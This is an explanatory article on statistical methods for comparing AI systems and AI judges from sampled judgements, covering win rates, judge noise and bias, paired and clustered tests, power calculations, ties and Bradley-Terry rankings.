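# Statistical comparison of AI systems and oversight models from sampled judgements

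## What is compared and where the noise comes from

Developers, buyers and regulators of AI often need to know which of two systems does better work. Much of that work has no answer key, so they rely on people or other AI models to judge the outputs. The comparison uses only a sample of the possible judgements, and the judges make mistakes. Statistical methods help to work out which system these judgements favour, and how strongly.

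### Systems and the models that oversee them

Evaluators most often use judgements to compare systems, meaning AI models or agents whose outputs someone judges, such as two chatbots answering the same question. They also compare oversight models, which judge other systems' work. Examples include a reward model that scores answers during training, an AI judge that picks the better of two answers, and a monitor that flags dangerous actions by an agent. To compare two oversight models, an evaluator checks their verdicts against reference labels, which are verdicts treated as correct. These labels usually come from human experts and can also be wrong.

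*GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, contains both kinds of comparison. To compare systems, experts in each occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI models, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Because expert time is expensive, the project also trained an automated grader to imitate the experts. The grader agreed with them 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

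The same AI model can be the judge when its verdicts are used as evidence about two chatbots, and an oversight model under comparison when those verdicts are tested against reference labels.

### The forms a judgement takes

The simplest judgement is a pass/fail label. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyses AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which AI judges mark each response as safe or unsafe. A score carries more detail. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations that AI judges rated from 1 to 10 and simulated mental-health sessions rated from 1 to 5. A pairwise preference records only which of two answers the judge preferred, though some setups also allow a tie.

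A multiple-choice exam needs no judge, since a program can compare each answer with the key. But for many complex, open-ended requests, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Chatbot Arena*, a definitive correct answer is hard to establish and sometimes unattainable. Their website (now called Arena) lets a visitor type any prompt, shows answers from two anonymous models side by side, and asks for a vote, with buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". They chose votes over absolute scores because they doubted that a large crowd could be made to follow one grading rubric.

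AI judges also differ in how strictly they use a rating scale. In data from Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to one set of questions averaged 9.62 when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge and 7.91 when GPT-5.2 was. Pairwise preferences avoid this problem because the same judge sees both answers, but a vote doesn't show how large the difference was. Leaderboards usually convert many such votes into Bradley-Terry scores, which are strength ratings whose differences predict win probabilities.

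### The target win rate

Before asking whether A beats B, one has to fix what "beats" means. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, give a definition that suits most purposes. For each prompt *x* there is some probability π(*x*) that a judge will prefer A's answer to B's. Each prompt also has a weight *p*(*x*), its share among the prompts one cares about. The target win rate is the weighted average

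μ = Σ *p*(*x*) π(*x*),

and A is the preferred system if μ exceeds one half. With two equally weighted prompts whose preference probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the target win rate is 0.75.

The choice of weights can decide which system wins. Suppose instead that the probability of preferring A to B is 0.9 on coding prompts and 0.3 on legal ones. A user who sends equal numbers of each gets a target win rate of 0.60 and should choose A. A law firm that sends three legal prompts for every coding prompt gets 0.45 and should choose B. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) builds on this point by averaging predicted win rates over any collection of prompts the reader supplies, such as one person's chat history or one company's use.

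In real votes, a model's rank can depend heavily on the type of prompt. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 Arena judgements of 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, which presumably reflects who visits the site more than what people in general want from a chatbot. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) found that the estimated order of five older models also changed as prompts grew longer, though for long prompts the data could no longer separate several of them.

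### Prompts, answers and judges

If a comparison is repeated from scratch, the result will differ because the evaluator draws different prompts and the systems, which generate text partly at random, give different answers even to the same prompts. The verdict also depends on the judge and the instructions the judge received.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population, and splits the variance of a score (its average squared distance from the mean) into a part due to which questions were drawn and a part that remains once the question is fixed. In the two-prompt example, if a win for A counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the target win rate is 0.75 and the variance of a single verdict on a randomly drawn prompt is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The preference probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 each lie 0.15 from their mean, so the choice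 of prompt contributes 0.15² = 0.0225. The remaining 0.165, which is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.6 × 0.4, comes from the answers and the judge. The prompts account for only 12% of the variance here, but their share would be larger for two systems with sharply different specialities.

Noise from the choice of prompts matters when evaluators want to generalize beyond the prompts they tested. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of the wider accuracy are more uncertain, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly beyond it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the noise from choosing questions data noise and the noise from sampling a model's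 answers prediction noise, and points out that rerunning a model on the same questions reveals only prediction noise. That is enough if the questions themselves are the goal, as with a list of open problems in mathematics, but most evaluators want to know about prompts they have not tried.

Judges also add variation. When five AI judges rated five models on the 1-to-10 questions that Zhu and colleagues studied, three different models came first, depending on the judge. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it judged itself, but the panel as a whole ranked it last.

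The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as well, although the evidence is uneven:

- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put ten questions to two AI judges, twenty times under each of two equivalent instructions. The majority verdict stayed the same on eight questions for one judge and seven for the other. Ten questions is a very small test.
- *JudgeSense* (2026) is much larger, with 880 items and 25 judges, and it also subtracts each judge's disagreement with itself on an identical prompt. Rewording still lowered agreement on all four tasks, by a practically meaningful amount on two of them.
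- In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests AI judges on agents' use of software tools, replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction cut one judge's agreement with the reference labels by 4.8 to 6.5 points. Changing the randomness setting moved it by at most 0.6. With another judge and another system, the effect of format differed in size and, on hard queries, even in direction.

Messing's results on the safety labels may explain some of this unevenness. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average safety rating, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. A phrase that made one judge stricter did not have the same effect on another. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8%, the largest share.

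### Noise and bias

Some of these errors are noise, which varies from one judgement to the next, sometimes favouring A and sometimes B, and so averages out as data accumulate. Bias does not average out, because it pushes the same way every time. A judge who prefers long answers will still prefer them after ten thousand comparisons. The same is true of position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears on the screen.

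Zhu and colleagues give a formula that shows the difference. If one judge scores one answer to each of *n* prompts, the variance of the average score is

(σ²<sub>prompt</sub> + σ²<sub>answer</sub> + σ²<sub>residual</sub>) / *n* + σ²<sub>judge</sub>,

where each σ² is the variance from one source and the residual collects whatever the other terms leave over. Only the bracket is divided by *n*. Their estimates for GPT-5.2 on 80 questions put the bracket at 1.274 and the judge term at 0.339. Dividing by 80 leaves 0.016 of noise beside 0.339 from the choice of judge. Four times as many questions would bring the noise down to 0.004 and leave the judge term where it was. Strictly, the judge term is a variance only before the evaluator picks a judge; afterwards it is a fixed error of unknown size. It does less harm in a comparison if the judge is equally harsh on both systems, since the harshness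 then cancels. Favouritism does not cancel. Averaging over several judges helps with the quirks of each, but a fault that all of them share survives in the average.

When measurements are biased, collecting more data can mislead by narrowing the confidence interval around the wrong number. Messing drew repeated samples from 4,676 Arena matches that AI judges had scored, and built the usual 95% interval from the verdicts of one judge under one wording. He then checked whether the intervals contained the average over three judges and five wordings. They did so at a reasonable rate with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The effect is well known in survey statistics. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. The survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by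 37% on average, while a designed survey of 2,700 was off by 14%.

Human votes contain both noise and bias. Jung and colleagues found over a thousand Arena prompts that were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of them. If those picks are arbitrary, they are mostly noise. On mathematics prompts where two AI models agreed that one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Some of the misses are surely slips, but style also seems to influence votes. That influence is bias for an evaluator who wants to know which system is more often correct, but it is part of what is being measured for one who wants to know which answers people like.

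### Four statistical terms and a running example

In an invented example, two assistants, A and B, each answer the same 400 prompts, drawn at random from the prompts that matter to the evaluator. One judge compares each pair of answers, with no ties allowed, and prefers A's answer on 216 prompts and B's on 184. A's observed win rate is 216/400, or 54%.

The **standard error** is the typical distance, due to sampling, between an estimate and its long-run average. For a proportion, Miller gives it as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the observed share and *n* is the number of judgements. Here that is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the standard error would take four times as many judgements, or 1,600.

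A 95% **confidence interval** runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, in this case from 49.1% to 58.9%. The 95% is how often such intervals would contain the true value over many repetitions, provided that the assumptions behind them hold. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists it as a common mistake to say that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, since the value is either inside that interval or outside it.

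The **p-value** is calculated under a hypothesis, usually that the systems are equally good. It is the probability of getting a result at least as far from an even split as the one observed, if that hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. Wasserstein and Lazar, writing for the American Statistical Association in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, stress that it is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. A small p-value may also mean that another assumption failed, such as the assumption that the prompts were drawn at random. Training only partly protects people from misreading these numbers. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants and found the same errors among students, researchers and teachers of statistics.

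**Power** is used to plan studies. It is the probability that a study of a given size will detect a difference of a given size, where "detect" usually means a p-value of 0.05 or less. Studies with good power can still appear to contradict each other. If a real difference exists and two independent teams each have 80% power to detect it, Greenland and colleagues calculate a 32% chance that only one will get a significant result.

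In the example, the 2.5 points cover random variation in the sampled prompts and answers and the judge's inconsistency between verdicts. They do not cover the choice of judge or the wording of the instructions, either of which could shift the 54% by an unknown amount. Sampling error alone leaves the data compatible with both a target win rate near 58%, a lead worth paying for, and one of exactly 50%.

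## Testing whether one system beats another

In the running example, the judge preferred assistant A on 216 prompts and assistant B on 184. Three standard calculations on those counts are all correct, but they rest on different assumptions and suit different decisions, so their results seem to conflict. The difference is not significant in a two-sided test, a Bayesian analysis puts the probability that A is better at 94.5%, and a Bayes factor is more than four to one in favour of exact equality.

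### Three calculations on one result

The two-sided test starts by assuming that the systems are equally good, so each judgement is like a fair coin toss. In 400 tosses, A would win 200 on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. The observed 216 wins are 1.6 standard deviations above that average (*z* = 1.6). Fair tosses would give a result at least that far from 200, in either direction, about 11% of the time, so the p-value is 0.11. Statisticians call this a sign test because it uses only the direction of each preference.

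A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible target win rates before any data are seen. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *S* wins in *N* judgements, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *N* − *S*. Here the posterior is Beta(217, 185), which is centred at 54% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points and has 94.5% of its probability above one half.

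A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If the systems are equal, the probability of exactly 216 wins is 0.0111. If instead every win rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then every count from 0 to 400 is equally likely, and 216 has a probability of 1/401, or 0.0025. The Bayes factor is about 4.45 in favour of equality.

The first two calculations hardly differ. The posterior probability that B is better is 5.5%, which is half the p-value, and with a uniform prior and a sample this large it will always be close to half. People reach different conclusions because they apply different standards. A researcher who uses the 0.05 threshold in effect requires 97.5% confidence about which assistant is better, while a buyer who has to pick one needs only more than 50%.

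The Bayes factor differs because it treats exact equality as a separate hypothesis. A uniform prior gives no probability to a win rate of exactly one half, because it spreads its probability over infinitely many values. If exact equality and the uniform alternative are equally likely at the outset, the posterior probabilities are 82% for equality, 17% for A being better and 1% for B being better. If the systems differ, the probability that A is better is still 94.5%.

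The Bayes factor also depends heavily on the alternative, so it means little unless the evaluator states which alternative was used. A uniform alternative puts 80% of its probability on win rates below 40% or above 60%, where a split of 216 to 184 would be very surprising. If the alternative allows only rates between 40% and 60%, the factor changes to about 1.1 to 1 in favour of a difference. Sample size affects the factor too. With 40,000 judgements split 20,160 to 19,840, *z* is again 1.6 and the p-value again 0.11, but the factor against the uniform alternative is 44 to 1 in favour of equality.

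The p-value suits public claims and rules that a team applies repeatedly. If a team announces a winner only when the p-value is below 0.05, it will announce a winner in about 5% of its comparisons between equal systems. This assumes that the team fixed the number of judgements in advance rather than stopping when the result looked good.

The posterior is more useful when a choice can't wait. A buyer who needs one of two equally priced assistants should take A. If A costs more and is worth the extra money only with a win rate above 52%, there is a 79% probability that it is worth it.

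The Bayes factor makes most sense when two systems could be exactly equal, for example when a provider may have changed a model without renaming it. Nobody expects two independently trained models to be exactly equal, so the factor of 4.45 is of little use for comparing them.

None of these results would justify saying that the assistants are about equally good. To support such a claim, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero difference that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. In the example, that interval runs from 49.9% to 58.1%, so an evaluator could say only that the target win rate is within 8.1 points of an even split.

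### Paired analysis

A vote compares two answers to the same prompt directly. When graders mark each answer separately as right or wrong, the evaluator has to pair the marks by prompt afterwards, and many evaluators used to skip this step. The usual starting point for this topic is Miller's 2024 paper, which applied standard methods from experimental science to language-model tests. At the time, developers commonly printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was significant. The report on Meta's Llama 3 models did give confidence intervals, but it calculated them separately for each model.

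To see what pairing adds, let *a* and *b* be the two systems' scores on an item and *d* = *a* − *b* the difference. The amount by which *d* departs from its average is the departure of *a* minus the departure of *b*. Squaring this and averaging over the items gives

Var(*d*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*),

and the standard error of the average difference is √(Var(*d*)/*n*). The covariance is the average product of the two departures. It is positive when both systems tend to fail on the same items, and subtracting it removes the noise from shared difficulty. An unpaired analysis leaves it out.

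Suppose, in a second invented example, that two systems answer the same 400 items with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 244 | 36 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 100 |

A is right on 280 of the 400 items (70%) and B on 264 (66%). The variances are 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. If we ignore the covariance, the standard error of the 4-point gap is √(0.4344/400), or 3.3 points, which gives *z* = 1.2 and a p-value of 0.22. The covariance is the share of items that both get right minus the product of the two accuracies, 0.61 − 0.70 × 0.66 = 0.148. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the variances gives Var(*d*) = 0.1384 and a standard error of 1.9 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.4 to 7.6 points.

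McNemar's test (1947) is a simpler way to make this comparison. It sets aside the 344 items on which the systems did equally well and applies the sign test to the other 56, where A won 36 and B won 20. If the systems were equal, the difference between those counts would have a standard deviation of √56, so *z* = 16/√56 = 2.1 and the p-value is 0.03. Wang shows that this test, the variance formula and the bootstrap (which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing items) give nearly the same answer when samples are reasonably large.

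In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, for a total of 40 pairings. In the median pairing, an unpaired analysis would have needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. In theory, this factor is about 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the two systems' scores. In the invented example, *r* is 0.68 and the factor is about 3.

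Even with pairing, a small test can't reliably separate systems with similar scores. On the 268 questions of *DRBENCHER* (2026), which tests whether agents can look up facts and calculate with them, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, a difference that was not significant under McNemar's test (p = 0.243). Opus's lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, was significant (p < 0.001).

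Wang measured paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Readers can use this as a rule of thumb when a published table gives only each model's accuracy and the number of questions. In the example, the rule gives 2.3 points, while the actual paired standard error is 1.9. The rule works less well on multiple-choice tests where models score near chance, and Wang checked it only on tests with right and wrong answers, not on preferences.

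### When judgements come in clusters

So far, each of the 400 judgements has concerned a different prompt. If the evaluator instead collected four judgements on each of 100 prompts, judgements of the same prompt would tend to agree, because A does better on some prompts than on others. The later judgements of each prompt would therefore add less information than the first.

Let σ² be the variance of a single judgement and ρ the correlation between two judgements of the same prompt. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For *m* judgements of one prompt there are *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Adding these up over *k* independent prompts, and dividing by the square of the total number of judgements, gives the variance of the overall average:

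(σ² / *km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The part before the bracket is the usual formula for *km* independent judgements. Statisticians call the bracket the design effect. With four judgements per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1.6, so the 400 judgements give the same precision as 250 independent ones. The standard error rises by a factor of √1.6, from 2.5 points to about 3.2, and the p-value for the 216 to 184 result rises from 0.11 to 0.21.

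Real clusters differ in size, and nobody knows the correlation within them in advance. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for both. For each cluster, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each score, adds up the results, and squares the total. The evaluator then adds these squares across clusters, takes the square root, and divides by the total number of scores. For a paired comparison, the evaluator applies the same formula to the differences between the two systems' scores.

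The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. The correction almost doubled the standard error on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

Another method is to resample whole clusters. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model seeks resources it doesn't need, and had another model rephrase them into 180 prompts. Because paraphrases of the same question are not independent evidence, Kaplan computed confidence intervals by resampling the 30 questions 10,000 times, keeping each question's six paraphrases together.

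Sometimes it isn't obvious what the clusters are. Kotawala examined the top ten models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, an exam with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would be enough to detect. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but with an average of 859 questions per subject the design effect was 31.5, which raised the required number of questions to 13,621. Whether that correction is right depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The choice of subjects adds no sampling error to a comparison of the models on these 14 subjects, in these proportions. It does add error if the evaluator wants to generalize to other subjects, and 14 is a small sample for that purpose.

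Even the clustered standard error can be too small when there are few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the differences between clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), uses mixed models, a related approach that estimates each item's difficulty along with each system's performance.

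### New prompts or more repeats

The variance formula also shows how to spend a budget. Rearranged, it becomes

(σ² / *k*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*].

Repeated judgements of the same prompt shrink only the second term in the bracket. With 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error cannot fall below 2.2 points, however many times the judge looks at each prompt. Adding new prompts shrinks both terms, so if a new prompt costs no more than a repeat, every judgement should go to a new prompt.

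In practice someone has to write or collect each prompt and run both systems on it. Suppose that this costs *c* times as much as one judgement. A design with *k* prompts and *m* judgements of each then costs *k*(*c* + *m*), and the best *m* is the one that minimizes cost times variance:

(*c* + *m*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*].

When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on *m*: *m*ρ, which grows with it, and *c*(1 − ρ)/*m*, which shrinks. Their product is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

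*m* = √(*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ).

With a correlation of 0.2, the best number of judgements per prompt is 2√*c*, where *c* is the cost of a new prompt relative to that of a judgement. If a new prompt costs four times as much as a judgement, the best number is four. One judgement per prompt is better than two when *c* is below 2ρ/(1 − ρ), which here means that a new prompt costs less than half as much as a judgement.

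A repeat can mean either judging new answers from both systems or judging the same two answers again. Repeats with new answers average out the randomness in both the answers and the judge. Judging the same answers again averages out only the judge's randomness, so the correlation between repeated judgements is higher.

Wang's measurements give some idea of how large the correlation is on tests with right and wrong answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the paired standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half of that due to random variation in the answers. In the notation above, that means a correlation below 0.2. For two versions of a model in training, tested on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about one sixth and the correlation about 0.03. Repeats are very effective in such cases:

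- In the SWE-bench comparison, an unpaired analysis found nothing. Pairing gave a *z* of 1.7, and averaging each model's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5.
- HumanEval has only 164 programming problems. At an accuracy of about 50%, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing or averaging alone brings this down to 8 points, and the two together to between 2 and 4.

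But averaging can also make trivial differences significant. Wang gives the example of two models that answer each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly with probabilities of 60% and 61%. With enough repeats, the second will be significantly better, although both would score 100% by majority vote over their own answers.

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to remove the randomness from its answers. In one example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With one answer per question, the variance of a score is 1/4, and repeating each question can bring it down to 1/12. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between the questions, so repeating them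 no longer reduces it.

A more consistent judge may not add much precision. In Kaplan's experiments, the judge, an AI model that classified the replies, contributed between 2% and 16% of the variability, and the tested models' randomness contributed most of the rest. A better judge might still reduce bias, which these figures don't measure.

### How many judgements are enough

Suppose that A's target win rate really is 54%. How many judgements would it take to show that A is better? To get a p-value below 0.05, the observed win rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The 4-point lead must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, this gives

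*n* = (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.04)² = 1,225.

These judgements must be independent. With four judgements per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between judgements on the same prompt, the design effect raises the number needed to 1,960 judgements, or 490 prompts. Halving the lead would quadruple the number needed, and detecting a win rate of 51% would require 19,600 independent judgements.

If system A's true win rate is 54%, a study with 400 judgements has only a 36% chance of detecting that A is better. A's observed win rate has to reach 54.9% to be significant, so any significant result in A's favour from a study of this size overstates its true lead.

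For graded items the calculation is the same, with the variance of the paired difference in place of 0.25. To detect the 4-point gap in the second example with 80% power, an evaluator would need about 680 items with a paired analysis and about 2,130 with an unpaired one. Miller's version of the formula separates the variation between items from the randomness of the answers, so evaluators can use it to calculate the effect of sampling several answers per question. In one hypothetical case with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

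Adapting an unpaired formula to a paired test can give the wrong sample size. In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their scores have a correlation of 0.30. A paired test needs 1,028 questions. An unpaired test would need 1,471 questions for each model, and multiplying this by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing gives 1,030, which is close enough. But a formula that counts only one model's variance gives 736, and the same multiplication reduces this to 515, half the number needed.

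Kotawala also applies the power calculation to published results, by comparing the size of a benchmark with the size needed to detect a gap as large as the one observed. Of the 40 pairings of small open models, 11 were compared on too small a benchmark, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. This standard is stricter than statistical significance, since a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 comes from a benchmark about half the required size ((1.96/2.8)² is 0.49). The 400 judgements in the running example are about a third of the required 1,225.

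All these calculations treat the judge as fixed. When Messing included variation between judges and between wordings of their instructions, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

### Small samples

The formulas based on *z* rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normal. The approximation can be poor with few scores. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual 95% interval for a model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

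The failure is clearest at extreme scores. If a system gets 20 out of 20 items right, the ordinary standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, as if the evaluator were certain that the system never fails. The Wilson interval, an older alternative that most statistical software includes, and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both put the lower limit at 84%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one because both are about as easy to compute as the ordinary interval and do no worse in large samples.

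The effective sample size in a paired test is the number of items on which the systems differ, which can be small even when the test is long. Suppose A alone is right on 9 of 400 items and B alone on 2. The normal approximation gives a *z* of 2.1 and a p-value of 0.035. The exact calculation, which treats the 11 items on which they differ as fair coin tosses, gives 0.065. But exact tests tend to be too cautious because the counts can change only in whole steps. The mid-p value is a compromise that includes only half the probability of the observed count, and here it is 0.039.

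Based on extensive simulations, Arawjo (2026) recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test for tests with 15 to 100 items in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, which aimed for 80% power, median power was 79% for the mid-p test and 76% for the exact test.

The choice of test occasionally changes whether a difference is statistically significant, even in a large sample. Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between the models Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. The p-value was 0.049 with the normal approximation and 0.054 with the exact test, and these are too close to justify different conclusions.

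### Ties

Many evaluators let the judge declare a tie. Suppose that out of 400 judgements, 172 favour A, 140 favour B and 88 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A a score of 216 out of 400, or 54%, as in the running example. But the evidence for A is somewhat stronger here, because the sign test uses only the 312 decided judgements. This gives *z* = 32/√312 = 1.8 instead of 1.6, with a p-value of 0.07. Forcing the judge to choose every time would add noise if it picked at random when the answers seemed equally good.

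Wang gives the correct variance for a single judgement, scored as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. It is *q*<sub>A</sub> + *q*<sub>B</sub> − (*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>)², where *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> are the shares of all judgements that each system wins. Splitting the ties in half and running the ordinary test on 216 against 184 would be wrong, because it treats ties as if they were as noisy as wins and losses.

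The test can leave out ties, but a win rate reported without them can be misleading. If A wins 30 judgements, B wins 10 and 360 are ties, A's lead is highly significant, with a *z* of 3.2. A wins 75% of the decided judgements, but its score is only 52.5% when ties count as half-wins, and a user would rarely notice the difference between the systems. A report should therefore give the number of wins for each system and the number of ties.

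### Software

By 2026 several free packages could run these tests automatically. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that takes a table of each system's score on each item and returns the average difference with a confidence interval and a p-value. It includes McNemar's test and a permutation test, which also works for graded scores. If two systems are equally good, swapping their labels on any item makes no difference on average. The permutation test therefore swaps labels at random many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. The library also has functions for clustered data and statistical power.

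Chandrahas used it to reanalyse a table from the Llama 3 report that gives nine models' scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. The report gave only overall accuracies, so Chandrahas had to run unpaired tests. A paired test on the answers to individual questions might well have shown some of those three gaps to be significant.

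Arawjo's package, evalstats, chooses the method based on the type of data and the sample size, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) describes another package that offers several of the same tests. Spark-LLM-Eval switches to the exact form of McNemar's test when the systems differ on fewer than 10 items, whereas evalci does so below 25.

A more important disagreement is about the bootstrap, which the evalci library uses for the confidence interval around every paired difference. In Arawjo's simulations of paired right-or-wrong scores, no bootstrap interval reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items, and Arawjo strongly advises against the method for samples under 100. Kotawala found that a paired bootstrap test worked well with 500 questions. With a few dozen items, the Bonett–Price interval would be a better choice. It is a formula for paired proportions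 that evalstats uses by default, and in Arawjo's tests it also had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian paired method of Bowyer and colleagues.

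## Turning pairwise results into a ranking

With more than two systems, evaluators rarely compare every pair equally often. New systems arrive, old ones disappear, and some pairs get far more votes than others. A system's raw win rate, the share of its comparisons it wins, therefore depends on its opponents as well as its own quality.

### When raw win rates mislead

Suppose judges compare four systems, W, X, S and Y, in three pairs, with 100 comparisons per pair. X beats W 70 times, S beats W 80 times, and S and Y each beat the other 50 times. By raw win rate, X comes first with 70%, followed by S with 65%, Y with 50% and W with 25%.

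But X faced only W, the weakest of the four, while Y faced only S. Y tied with S, and S beat W more often than X did, which suggests that Y is better than X. Odds (the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing) show by how much. X's odds against W are 70/30, or 2.33, and S's are 80/20, or 4. If Y is as strong as S, its odds against W are also 4. Dividing 4 by 2.33 gives Y odds of 1.71 against X, which is a win probability of 63%.

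The division assumes that one number per system is enough to predict every pairing. Nobody has compared X with Y directly, and X might have some quality that judges value when comparing it with Y. The 63% is also subject to sampling error from all three sets of comparisons.

Raw win rates are safe to use for ranking when every pair of systems is compared equally often, because each system then has the same opposition. A win rate of 70% is still meaningful only relative to the pool of opponents, and it will rise if weak systems join the pool.

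### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard version of this reasoning in 1952. Their model gives each system *i* a score θ<sub>*i*</sub>, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

*p*<sub>*ij*</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − θ<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>).

The odds are therefore e<sup>θ<sub>*i*</sub> − θ<sub>*j*</sub></sup>. If *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the number of times that *i* beat *j*, the probability of all the results together, called the likelihood, is

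L(θ) = ∏<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> *p*<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>*w*<sub>*ij*</sub></sup> *p*<sub>*ji*</sub><sup>*w*<sub>*ji*</sub></sup>.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that maximize this product. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero shows that, at the maximum, each system's predicted number of wins against the opponents it faced equals its actual number of wins. So if every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry order is the same as the order of raw win rates.

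The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found a simple way to solve these conditions in 1929, while working on chess tournaments. Write *s*<sub>*i*</sub> = e<sup>θ<sub>*i*</sub></sup> for a system's strength and *n*<sub>*ij*</sub> for the number of times *i* and *j* met. Start with every strength at 1, and then repeatedly replace each one with

(total wins of *i*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [*n*<sub>*ij*</sub> / (*s*<sub>*i*</sub> + *s*<sub>*j*</sub>)].

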